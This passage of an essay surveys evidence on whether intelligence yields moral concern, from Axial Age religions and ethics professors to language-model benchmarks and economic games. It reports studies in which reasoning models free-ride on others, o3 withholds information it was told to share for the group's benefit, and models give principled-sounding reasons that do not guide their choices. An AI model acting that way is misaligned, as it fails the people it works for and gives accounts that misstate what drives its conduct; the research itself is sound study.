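The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and people have written moral philosophy for less than 3,000 years, about 1 per cent of that time. Human brains were much the same for tens of thousands of years before then, so selection cannot have shaped them for writing moral philosophy.

The dates are weaker evidence about moral reflection in general, because conversation leaves no physical trace. Egyptian scribes were copying moral advice about four thousand years ago, and people surely argued about fairness long before writing existed. But the appearance of moral doctrines in several places at roughly the same time needs an explanation, and one proposal is that people had become richer.

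Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015), in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, studied the two centuries after 500 BCE. Traditions that taught self-discipline and often a strict morality, such as Stoicism, Buddhism and Daoism, emerged in that period in the eastern Mediterranean, the Ganges valley, and the river valleys of northern and central China. Energy use in these regions had risen sharply just before. The study's statistical model linked the timing to economic development, not to population size or the complexity of states.

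Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* gives the threshold as 20,000 calories a day per person. This counts fuel and raw materials as well as food, so it is roughly eight to ten times what an adult needs to eat. Baumard and colleagues suggest that people with insecure lives do best to grab what they can, whereas secure people can safely be patient and cooperative, and will like doctrines that praise these traits. They also mention literacy and city life as possible causes. These seem at least as important as affluence for moral philosophy, which depends heavily on writing and on meeting people who disagree.

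The biologist Bernard Crespi told Scientific American that the causation might run the other way, since religion could make people richer by helping them cooperate. Peter Turchin, a historian of social complexity, objected in *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?* that the study treated each region as either having made the change or not, and that it left out Egypt and Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Iran. The energy figures for the period are also much less reliable than the article implied. A reader of Turchin's post proposed a weaker, more plausible version of the theory. People on the edge of starvation have nothing to renounce, so poverty may have prevented asceticism without wealth having caused it. Another reader pointed out that today the poorest people, and those nearest to war, tend to be the most concerned with moralising religion.

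There is also contrary evidence. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* reports that, among nearly 600 societies, belief in moral codes backed by gods was more common where resources were scarce and the climate was unstable.

Turchin wanted researchers to break the change into parts and date each one separately. Researchers did this with Seshat, a databank of historical evidence he helped build. They listed twelve traits that scholars associate with the "Axial Age", the period from about 800 to 200 BCE in which these traditions supposedly transformed the world. The traits included moralising norms, a duty to help others, and laws that bind rulers. The researchers recorded which traits were present in ten regions in each century over some five thousand years. Scholars usually count five of these regions as centres of the change, and the other five served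 as a comparison.

They found no single age of change. Egypt had many of the traits centuries too early. Cambodia acquired several of them in the early first millennium CE, long before Buddhism became widespread there. As Italy became Christian, its rulers grew more autocratic. The new doctrines generally made stronger claims about equality than the older ones, but rarely extended that equality to women. The researchers found fairly strong moral teaching in every region except Greece before the period began.

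This is a serious problem for any theory that explains the Axial Age by something that happened just before it, though it doesn't show that prosperity made no difference. The researchers also accepted that nobody can measure changes in ways of thinking directly, so their data cover norms and institutions, not how people reasoned about them. Greece, the exception, was the only place in the sample without strong moral teaching beforehand, yet it produced Socrates and Aristotle. This suggests that moral philosophy and moralising religion may have had partly different causes.

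*Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2023), a later study using Seshat data, instead found that war between groups, together with the resources to support it, played a major part in the growth of both complex societies and moralising religions. If so, doctrines spread partly because they helped armies and states hold together. That would explain why people learned to sacrifice themselves for strangers on their own side, but not why anyone would sympathise with strangers on the other side.

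### Conditions for a wider morality

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain how moral concern could extend to people of no strategic use. They think the usual evolutionary theories, which hold that morality evolved to help groups compete, cannot account for the more inclusive parts of modern morality. They also reject the common inference from these theories that humans must be tribal by nature.

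Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility towards outsiders works like the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect the chemical traces of predators while they are developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Hostility makes sense where strangers bring disease, raid for food or compete for land, but elsewhere it deprives people of trade, marriages and allies. People who could adjust their hostility to the circumstances would have done better than people who were always hostile. Humans learn the signs of danger from what others tell them as well as from experience, so whole societies can learn to fear a group that has done them no harm. The adjustment is a matter of degree, since a morality can be broad in some respects and narrow in others.

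Our closest relatives fit the idea. Chimpanzees depend on scarce, scattered food, and their groups raid and kill one another. Bonobos have plentiful food and live fairly peacefully beside their neighbours. But bonobos seem to have become peaceful through genetic change after they separated from chimpanzees, so they are evidence that plenty favours peace without showing that a single mind can adjust in both directions. Long-distance trade, which began very early in human prehistory, also fits the idea because it would have been difficult for people who attacked every stranger.

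Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it becomes common and stable only where people have escaped the hardships of early human life. It can shrink again if those hardships return or people merely come to believe they have, and leaders sometimes benefit from spreading that belief. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls "luxury good" a strange term but accepts that recent moral progress has been substantial. The theory gives considerable support to doubts about such progress, because concern for outsiders that disappears under threat is missing when they need it most.

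The model also does not fully explain why people widen their morality. As Buchanan and Powell themselves say, a lack of hostility is not the same as moral concern. Traders can deal politely with foreigners for centuries without thinking that foreigners have rights. Good conditions make wider moral concern possible, but something else has to bring it about. The obvious candidates are the sympathy that Darwin described and the reasoning that Singer described, but the model does not show how much each contributes.

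### Genetic, cultural and personal rewards

"Moral reflection was unrewarded" can mean that it did not help people leave descendants, that moral ideas did not spread, or that the people who reflected gained nothing from it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A celibate Buddhist monk leaves no descendants, but his teaching may spread across a continent, and villagers bow to him and give him food every morning.

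The genetic claim is probably right about systematic moral philosophy, which is recent, which few people have ever practised, and whose conclusions often favour people outside the family. Hume and Kant had no children. The family register of Confucius lists some two million descendants, but anyone of his time whose line survived probably has about as many. Nobody has properly measured how practising moral philosophy affects reproduction, and 3,000 years is long enough for selection to have made small changes. But it is hard to see how selection for writing ethics could have given humans the ability to write it. The claim is much less likely to be true of ordinary moral argument, which may well have helped people to keep partners and avoid punishment for as long as they have had language.

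The claim that culture did not reward moral reflection is mostly false. People widely copied ideas about right and wrong, and missionaries, schools and armies spread some of them far. *Religion and Morality* describes the theory that belief in moralising gods spread because the groups that held it prospered. This kind of reward favours doctrines that win converts or hold a group together, which may not be the ones with the best arguments.

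The personal claim is false for many of the most important moral thinkers. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates remarks that Protagoras, who taught virtue for a fee, had made more money than the sculptor Phidias and ten others put together. Confucius attracted students and hoped for high office. Aristotle taught the young Alexander the Great. Even philosophers who refused payment had admirers, and Darwin thought that the wish for the good opinion of others strongly influenced conduct. The rewards were not reliable, since Socrates was executed, but more people will try to be wise in a society that honours wise teachers.

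Moral reflection was unrewarded only in the sense that natural selection did not favour systematic moral philosophy or its widest conclusions. Selection did favour the abilities and feelings that philosophers used, and their work brought them rewards during their lives. The byproduct is therefore narrower than the optimists need. The human case shows that when creatures already care about fairness and what their companions think of them, and already have to defend themselves with reasons, some of them will eventually take the reasoning beyond anything selection favoured. It does not show that the ability to solve problems is enough by itself.

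A system that trains alone on tasks has no partner who can leave, no group to punish it and nobody to persuade. Such training might still produce some of what Mercier and Sperber describe. A system that gets better at mathematics has to get better at catching mistakes in arguments, and it could apply that skill to a moral argument if someone gave it one. But without norms of its own, or anything like a wish for approval, it would have little reason to start a moral argument, and nothing in its training would make it act on the conclusion.

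The blog post *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* similarly distinguishes minds that evolve from minds that somebody builds. An evolved social animal can be expected to have some idea of fairness, whereas a built mind will take its goals from its makers if they are competent. Developers could supply some of the missing rewards by training systems in groups whose members choose their partners, or by rewarding a system for giving good moral reasons. Language models are also first trained on the writing of people who grew up among critics and admirers, so they may inherit some of the effects of those rewards without having received them.

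## Does intelligence bring moral concern, or only skill at moral reasoning?

If intelligence brought moral concern, more intelligent people should generally be kinder, and professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Psychologists and philosophers have studied both predictions. Researchers have since investigated similar questions in language models, which they can test with and without extra reasoning.

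### Clever people and callous people

Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cold willingness to manipulate others) the "dark triad". Ernest O'Boyle, Donelson Forsyth and colleagues (2013) combined 48 independent samples in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of these traits. This doesn't support either of two popular ideas, that evil geniuses use their good minds to exploit people or that people cheat because they are not clever enough to succeed honestly.

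The results varied a lot between samples, so ability may matter in some settings. An optimist could reply that these samples included only humans, who differ very little from each other compared with how much a person differs from a dog. Ayala's argument, for instance, is about reaching human-level intelligence, not exceeding the human average. Still, if more intelligence steadily brought more concern for others, we would expect to see the effect among people, and we don't.

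Psychopathy is the most interesting of the three traits because it seems to remove concern but not intelligence. Most small children say that a boy may wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic prisoners treated both kinds of act as equally wrong, which suggested that they could not tell morality from convention.

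Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) suspected that such prisoners were trying to make a good impression by condemning everything. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, they gave 109 offenders a mixed list of acts and told them how many of the acts would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. The offenders had to say which ones, so condemning everything no longer helped. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

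So people who care little about others can still recognise a moral wrong, and they do it better if they are more intelligent. But the test is easy, because someone can learn which acts society condemns just as he learns which side of the road to drive on. The offenders did not have to work out anything new.

Harder tests usually start from Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted people's moral reasons into six stages. In the lowest stages people want to avoid punishment or get something for themselves. In the middle ones they want to meet expectations and keep the law, and in the highest they appeal to general principles such as rights. Kohlberg's best-known dilemma is about Heinz, who cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. In a later questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, people read a list of considerations for each dilemma and choose which matter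 most. Those who choose the principled ones get high scores.

In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* (1995), Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow studied intellectually gifted adolescents, who do unusually well on the test, and concluded that the adolescents' advantage came from verbal ability. Stephen Thoma and colleagues replied in 1999 that scores still help to predict people's opinions on public issues after allowing for verbal ability. Augusto Blasi had looked at conduct rather than opinions in a 1980 review of some 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with what they did. Most found a link, but usually a modest one.

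Intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperation benefits them. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Groups of high scorers kept up cooperation much better than groups of low scorers. Agreeableness, which is closer to ordinary kindness, made a difference only for a while. The high scorers could cooperate without caring about their partners, because they needed only the instrumental intelligence to see that cheating would reduce their own later payoffs.

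### Ethics professors and ethics students

Ethics professors are a good test of whether moral reasoning improves conduct, because they do more moral reasoning than almost anyone else. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors outside philosophy. Among the ethicists, 60 per cent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors.

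The survey also covered voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and about six in ten replied, whatever their field. Ethicists held stricter views on several questions but overall behaved much like everyone else. Schwitzgebel's earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), found that specialist ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable philosophy books. Nobody knows who took them, but few people outside the subject would want them.

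These comparisons cannot show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had become chemists. People who find it hard to be good may be drawn to ethics. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. A professor with this aim may conclude that everybody, including her, is behaving badly, and still see no reason to behave better than the others.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a controlled study that Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran in four large philosophy classes. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) describes how they assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

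Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

An ordinary class changed what people bought. The argument may not have been the only cause, because the video or a persuasive teaching assistant might have mattered more. In a follow-up with 730 students, half also watched a film with footage of factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions. So the reading and discussion were probably enough to change opinions, though perhaps not diets.

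The students differ from a system trained on mathematics because most people dislike the idea of animals suffering before they take a philosophy class. They can learn from an argument that what they eat conflicts with something they already care about. The psychopathic offenders could presumably have followed the same article, but they might not have changed what they ate.

### How well do language models reason about ethics?

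Language models are good at producing moral arguments, but researchers disagree about how good, and about what this shows. In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench, a test based on 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers listed what a good analysis should do, such as mentioning a particular person the decision would affect. A second model checked how many of these things each answer did. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent, which many people took as evidence that the models reason rather badly about ethics.

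Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to write a list of criteria, but the models had to write an essay without seeing the list, and no sensible essay mentions everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write lists too, their lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. The models also raised many points the philosophers had left out. In a sample of cases that favoured the philosophers, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in a philosopher's.

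Zhu and Lazar also think the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. The instructions for MoReBench asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of the criteria demanded a particular wording or combined several requirements. Zhu and Lazar used one model to find and rewrite such criteria and another to check the changes. They changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

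The fairer comparison is convincing, but the rewriting of the criteria is less so, because more general criteria will raise anyone's score. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while the far larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. The new test apparently measures something that nearly every model can do. No philosopher has taken it, so nobody knows whether 89 is a good score. Zhu and Lazar accept that it does not check whether an argument is logically sound or whether its conclusion follows from the considerations it lists.

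Mistral 7B and three other small models wrote lists that covered 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as the leading models covered. This is relevant to the optimistic argument because, if knowing what matters morally came mainly from powerful general reasoning, the small models should have done much worse. Models more probably pick up this knowledge in pretraining.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Lazar contributed to, reached a less flattering result. The researchers gave six models twelve short moral stories from published research, and 590 people compared the models' answers with the best answer the researchers had chosen from members of the public for each story. Every model did at least as well as the humans on every measure. But published stories have already been tidied, so nearly every detail in them matters.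 When the researchers wrote twelve new stories that buried the morally important details among irrelevant ones, several of the models were significantly worse than people at finding what mattered. The six models are old by now, but it is still true that a tidy dilemma doesn't test whether someone would notice a morally important detail on their own, such as a colleague going quiet.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used Kohlberg's stages instead. They gave the Heinz dilemma and five other classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another model assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers. About 86 per cent of the answers fell in the two highest stages, compared with only about 20 per cent of human adults. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52, but the effect was small. Average stages ranged from 5.0 for the weakest model to 6.0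 for the strongest. The density and complexity of the writing predicted the stage better than model size did, which is similar to what Sanders and her colleagues found in gifted adolescents and suggests that a test of moral reasoning can easily end up measuring eloquence.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that training in good behaviour teaches models to talk like a mature moral thinker without reasoning like one, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Part of their evidence is that each model reached nearly the same stage on every dilemma. This is weak evidence, because a person with firm principles would do the same. Better evidence is that some models, mostly mid-sized ones, gave high-minded reasons for choices that suited a lower stage. However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage might decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he should not, so it is hard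 to assign a choice to a stage.

Zhu and Lazar are probably right about what the models know, and Kasat and colleagues are right that a model may give fluent moral reasons that don't guide its choices. The second point is consistent with Libert and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that rewording a dilemma could reverse a model's choice.

### Reasoning models and greed

Games with points test conduct more directly than essays do. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her own money and still taking her share of the pot.

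Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each of the eight models played a single-round, four-player game a hundred times, starting with 100 points each time. Contributions to the pot were doubled and split equally among the players, so a player who contributed 100 points got back 50, and each of the other three gained 50.

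| Company | Ordinary model | Times it contributed, out of 100 | Reasoning model | Times it contributed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Extended thinking hardly changed Claude's behavior in this game, but it lowered Claude's average gift from 41 to 32 when Claude could split 100 points with a partner. OpenAI's o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else. It did so 59 times out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

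Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it free-rode on their contributions. But GPT-4o contributed less and less in these groups, so everyone earned less than players in the all-GPT-4o groups.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a longer game with seven players and fifteen rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that humans contributed in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models' averages ranged from 5.4 tokens for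 o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

The difference in earnings was less clear. Ordinary models earned between 626 and 721 tokens over the game and reasoning models between 554 and 660, so some reasoning models did better than the lowest-earning ordinary one. The researchers also ran two of the five reasoning set-ups only once because of the cost. One of these was o3-mini at its highest setting, which contributed the most of the five and earned the least. Its players punished each other almost as often as they rewarded each other, and each punishment cost the group four tokens.

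This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks against the hope that better reasoning brings more concern for others. All these models are now old. OpenAI also released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and trained it differently, so the two differ in more than reasoning. Rewarding a model for correct answers might itself have changed its conduct as a side effect.

Li and Shirado partly avoided this problem by making one model reason more. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but only 33 per cent when it first worked through fifteen steps. This is better evidence that the reasoning mattered. However, GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which would probably lead it to keep the money.

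It is also unclear whether keeping the points was greedy. In a single round with strangers, the textbook answer is to contribute nothing, and the prompt did not specify a goal or whether the models would meet the other players again. A model that has learned to find correct answers may treat the game as an economics exam question. It also has no use for the points, so it has nothing to gain or lose either way. The result reflects how the model interprets the question at least as much as what it cares about.

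Li and Shirado borrowed their title from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people gave more in a public goods game when they had to decide quickly, and suggested that reflection makes people selfish. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the key experiment. Across all participants, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference.

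The effect reappeared only when the laboratories excluded people who had missed the deadline, as the original researchers had done. About two thirds of those under time pressure had missed it. People who answer in time probably differ from those who don't, for instance because they find the game easier to understand, so excluding the slow ones can create a difference that time pressure did not cause. If thinking does not make humans greedier, the models' behaviour is not a copied human tendency and needs another explanation.

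### What newer models do

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Guzman Piedrahita co-wrote, comes closest to repeating these experiments with newer models. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two similar games. In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but in the public goods game it kept its money about 80 per cent of the time.

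So whether a model reasoned no longer predicted whether it was generous or selfish. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the selfish models were following instructions. GPT-4o contributed almost every time in Li and Shirado's game, where nobody gave it a goal. The games differed in other ways too, but the instruction is the obvious explanation for much of the change.

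Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know what would make selfish players cooperate. On a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in single rounds, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that paid players for cooperating. Like Proto's clever students, the models cooperated when it benefited them, and their written reasoning mostly justified cooperating by their own gain.

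A model with more moral concern should also help when it loses nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that needed information other copies held. The copies could share it at no loss to themselves, and the researchers instructed every copy to maximise the group's total earnings. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of what was possible, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. Across eight models, general ability barely predicted the result.

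To find out why o3 did so badly, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it achieved only 15 per cent. It was withholding information it could have shared at no loss to itself. A small bonus for sharing helped models like this one. Eight models are too few to rule out some link between ability and cooperation, but o3 evidently had the ability to help, and it gained nothing by withholding information.

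In games with many rounds, newer models are not generally less cooperative than older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with computer-controlled partners. Older ordinary models cooperated 43 to 57 per cent of the time, and newer reasoning models 52 to 57 per cent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts.

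The newer models seemed to understand the game better. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with exploitative ones. In another game, where cooperating was always the best move for everyone, the newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' generosity may have been confusion. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

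*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. The models had similar skill at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or whether it was a reasoning model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extra thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. The difference between the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 was even smaller.

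Affonso tested the leading models less often than the small ones and against different opponents, so the exact figures need some caution. But the general pattern fits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's claim that AI gains ability at ethics by default, but not the disposition to act on it. It also counts against the simple idea that reasoning makes models greedy. As OpenAI's and Google's models became more capable over roughly the same period, cooperation fell from one generation to the next in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's.

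The last round of a repeated game is revealing because a player who defects then cannot suffer for it later. Humans usually cooperate in it only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, though it had cooperated more often than not until then. De Melo and colleagues found a similar pattern with generous partners. Claude 4.6 always cooperated at the end, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on its partner's reputation. All three had played perfectly in a version without a dilemma, so the difference was not due to how well they understood the game.

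Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training has led its models to value cooperation for its own sake. This is possible, but a model could behave the same way because it doesn't apply the textbook argument for defecting in the last round to its own choices, and nobody outside the companies can vary the training to test which explanation is right. Even if Affonso is right, the models' concern came from people who were trying to produce a considerate character, and a more intelligent model from another company did not develop it as a result of becoming more intelligent.

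## Does reflection find moral truth or extend the values a mind starts with?

Suppose a system trained only to succeed at tasks began to reflect on right and wrong, and cared about the answers. How pleased people should be depends on what reflection does. If it discovers moral truths the way mathematicians discover theorems, minds with very different histories should come to agree, and an AI system that reflected well would end up near the best human moral thinkers or ahead of them. If it only tidies and extends the values a mind already has, Darwin's hive-bees, who hold it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, might develop a sophisticated theory of that duty. An AI system could likewise reflect patiently and honestly and still end up far from anything humans would call moral.

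Moral realists think that at least some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone values, and antirealists deny this. Realists have better reason to expect humans and machines to agree on morality, but only if reflection can find such truths.

### Ruth, Karl and the hungry stranger

An imaginary case shows how people can reason equally well and still disagree. Ruth and Karl live in the same farming village. Both think that people should help someone in serious need if it takes little sacrifice, that they should treat others differently only if there is a relevant difference between them, and that parents may do more for their own children than for others. When two of Ruth's beliefs conflict, she gives up the one she is less sure of, and Karl does the same with his. This method aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgments about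 particular cases all fit together.

Ruth and Karl differ only about outsiders. Ruth's confidence that belonging to the village affects what one owes a person is three out of ten, and Karl's is nine.

In the first round, Ruth and Karl feed hungry neighbours and turn away hungry strangers during a hard winter. A friend points out that the strangers were just as hungry. Ruth is not sure enough that belonging to the community matters to keep turning strangers away, so she starts feeding them. Karl is more sure that belonging matters than that he has a duty to help everyone, so he limits the duty to members of one's own community.

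In the second round, a traveller abandons a baby on the road. Karl is certain that the village must take the baby in, so he concludes that membership can't depend on ancestry. He decides that it depends on sharing the village's life, and that anyone who settles there has the same claims as everyone else. Ruth realises that if strangers matter as much as neighbours, so do the people on the far side of the mountains, who are starving while she gives her children second helpings. But she is also sure that parents may favour their own children. She decides that children everywhere do best when their own parents look after them, which justifies ordinary care but not second helpings in a famine.

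In round three, the village has extra grain that could save twenty lives beyond the mountains or spare the village a hungry but not deadly spring. Ruth wants to send it and Karl wants to keep it. Ruth says that nobody chooses which side of the mountains to be born on. Karl replies that his daughter didn't choose to be his, and Ruth agrees that he may do more for her, which she has already explained by the good that parents do for children in general. Karl thinks she has it backwards, because he owes his daughter care simply because she is his daughter. Both now have consistent views and an answer to each other's objections.

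Reflection changed both of them, and it even made Karl more welcoming, because he was already certain about the baby. But they began the winter treating strangers the same way and now disagree about twenty lives, though neither has made a mistake in logic. Bentham's Bulldog's worry that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent applies to both. A realist will say that one of them is still wrong, and has to explain how anyone could find out which.

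### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that realists who take evolution seriously cannot explain how our values could match truths about value that exist independently of us. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. Hardly anyone thinks generous people deserve punishment. Selection explains this easily, since creatures that attacked their young and rewarded their enemies would have left few descendants.

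Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than finished moral judgments. A chimpanzee, for example, seems to feel that a favour calls for a favour. Culture and reflection then shape these tendencies, and people can reject some of them. But if the tendencies had been very different, the judgments would have been too. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not resent it.

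A realist must explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might get there, but only by luck, so most of our moral judgments are probably wrong. Few realists want to accept this.

They might answer that people can correct their values through reflection. Street replies that people can't examine all their values at once, because they have to rely on some while they examine others, as Ruth and Karl did. If selection distorted all of those values, reflection only compares mistaken judgments with other mistaken judgments. Street compares this to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

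If there is a relation, it may be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. This is a claim about evolution, so it has to compete with other explanations, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. A reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface helps because of the action it causes. Likewise, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not the judgment was true.

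The idea that selection favoured moral judgments because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce is clearer than the idea that selection tracked moral truth. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what harm would come to a creature that failed to notice an independent moral truth. The first idea also explains judgments that many people now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return the favour. Someone who thinks that selection tracked moral truth can hardly say that people have this feeling because outsiders matter less.

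Pain looks like the realist's best example, because it seems bad no matter what anyone thinks of it. Street points out that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She argues that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's minding it, so its badness is not independent of what creatures value.

Street concludes that values come from creatures that value things, though people can still be wrong about them. On one version of this view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve less is mistaken if he would give up the belief after thinking everything through, but not if he has already done so and still holds it. An AI system that started with very different values and reflected on them perfectly would not be mistaken either, however horrifying we found its conclusions.

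Some realists think they can answer the dilemma directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that selection tracked moral truth all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection gave us many true beliefs by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If not, many of our beliefs are false and realists should accept it. This argument may rescue realism, but it offers little hope for AI, because a system without pleasure and pain would lack the lucky starting point that humans may have had.

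### Reason as a byproduct

The most important realist reply here extends the optimistic argument by claiming that people reached moral truth by reasoning, as they reached higher mathematics. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar in correspondence with Street. He wrote that selection may have favoured the ability to respond to reasons in humans, just as it favoured speed in cheetahs. If that ability is general, a person who can respond to a reason for thinking that a lion is near might also respond to a reason for feeding a stranger.

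Street argues against the idea that moral insight is a byproduct of other abilities. She agrees that our ancestors didn't need astrophysics, but they did need to find out about the physical world around them, and astrophysics extends that ability. She asks what everyday ability moral insight extends. If it extends a basic ability to recognise moral truths, the realist has to explain how that ability evolved, and the dilemma returns. If it extends an ability that had nothing to do with moral truth, people were astonishingly lucky that the result detects exactly the truths realists believe in. She argues that elaborate abilities don't arise by such luck, just as nobody thinks the human eye is a side effect of selection for something else.

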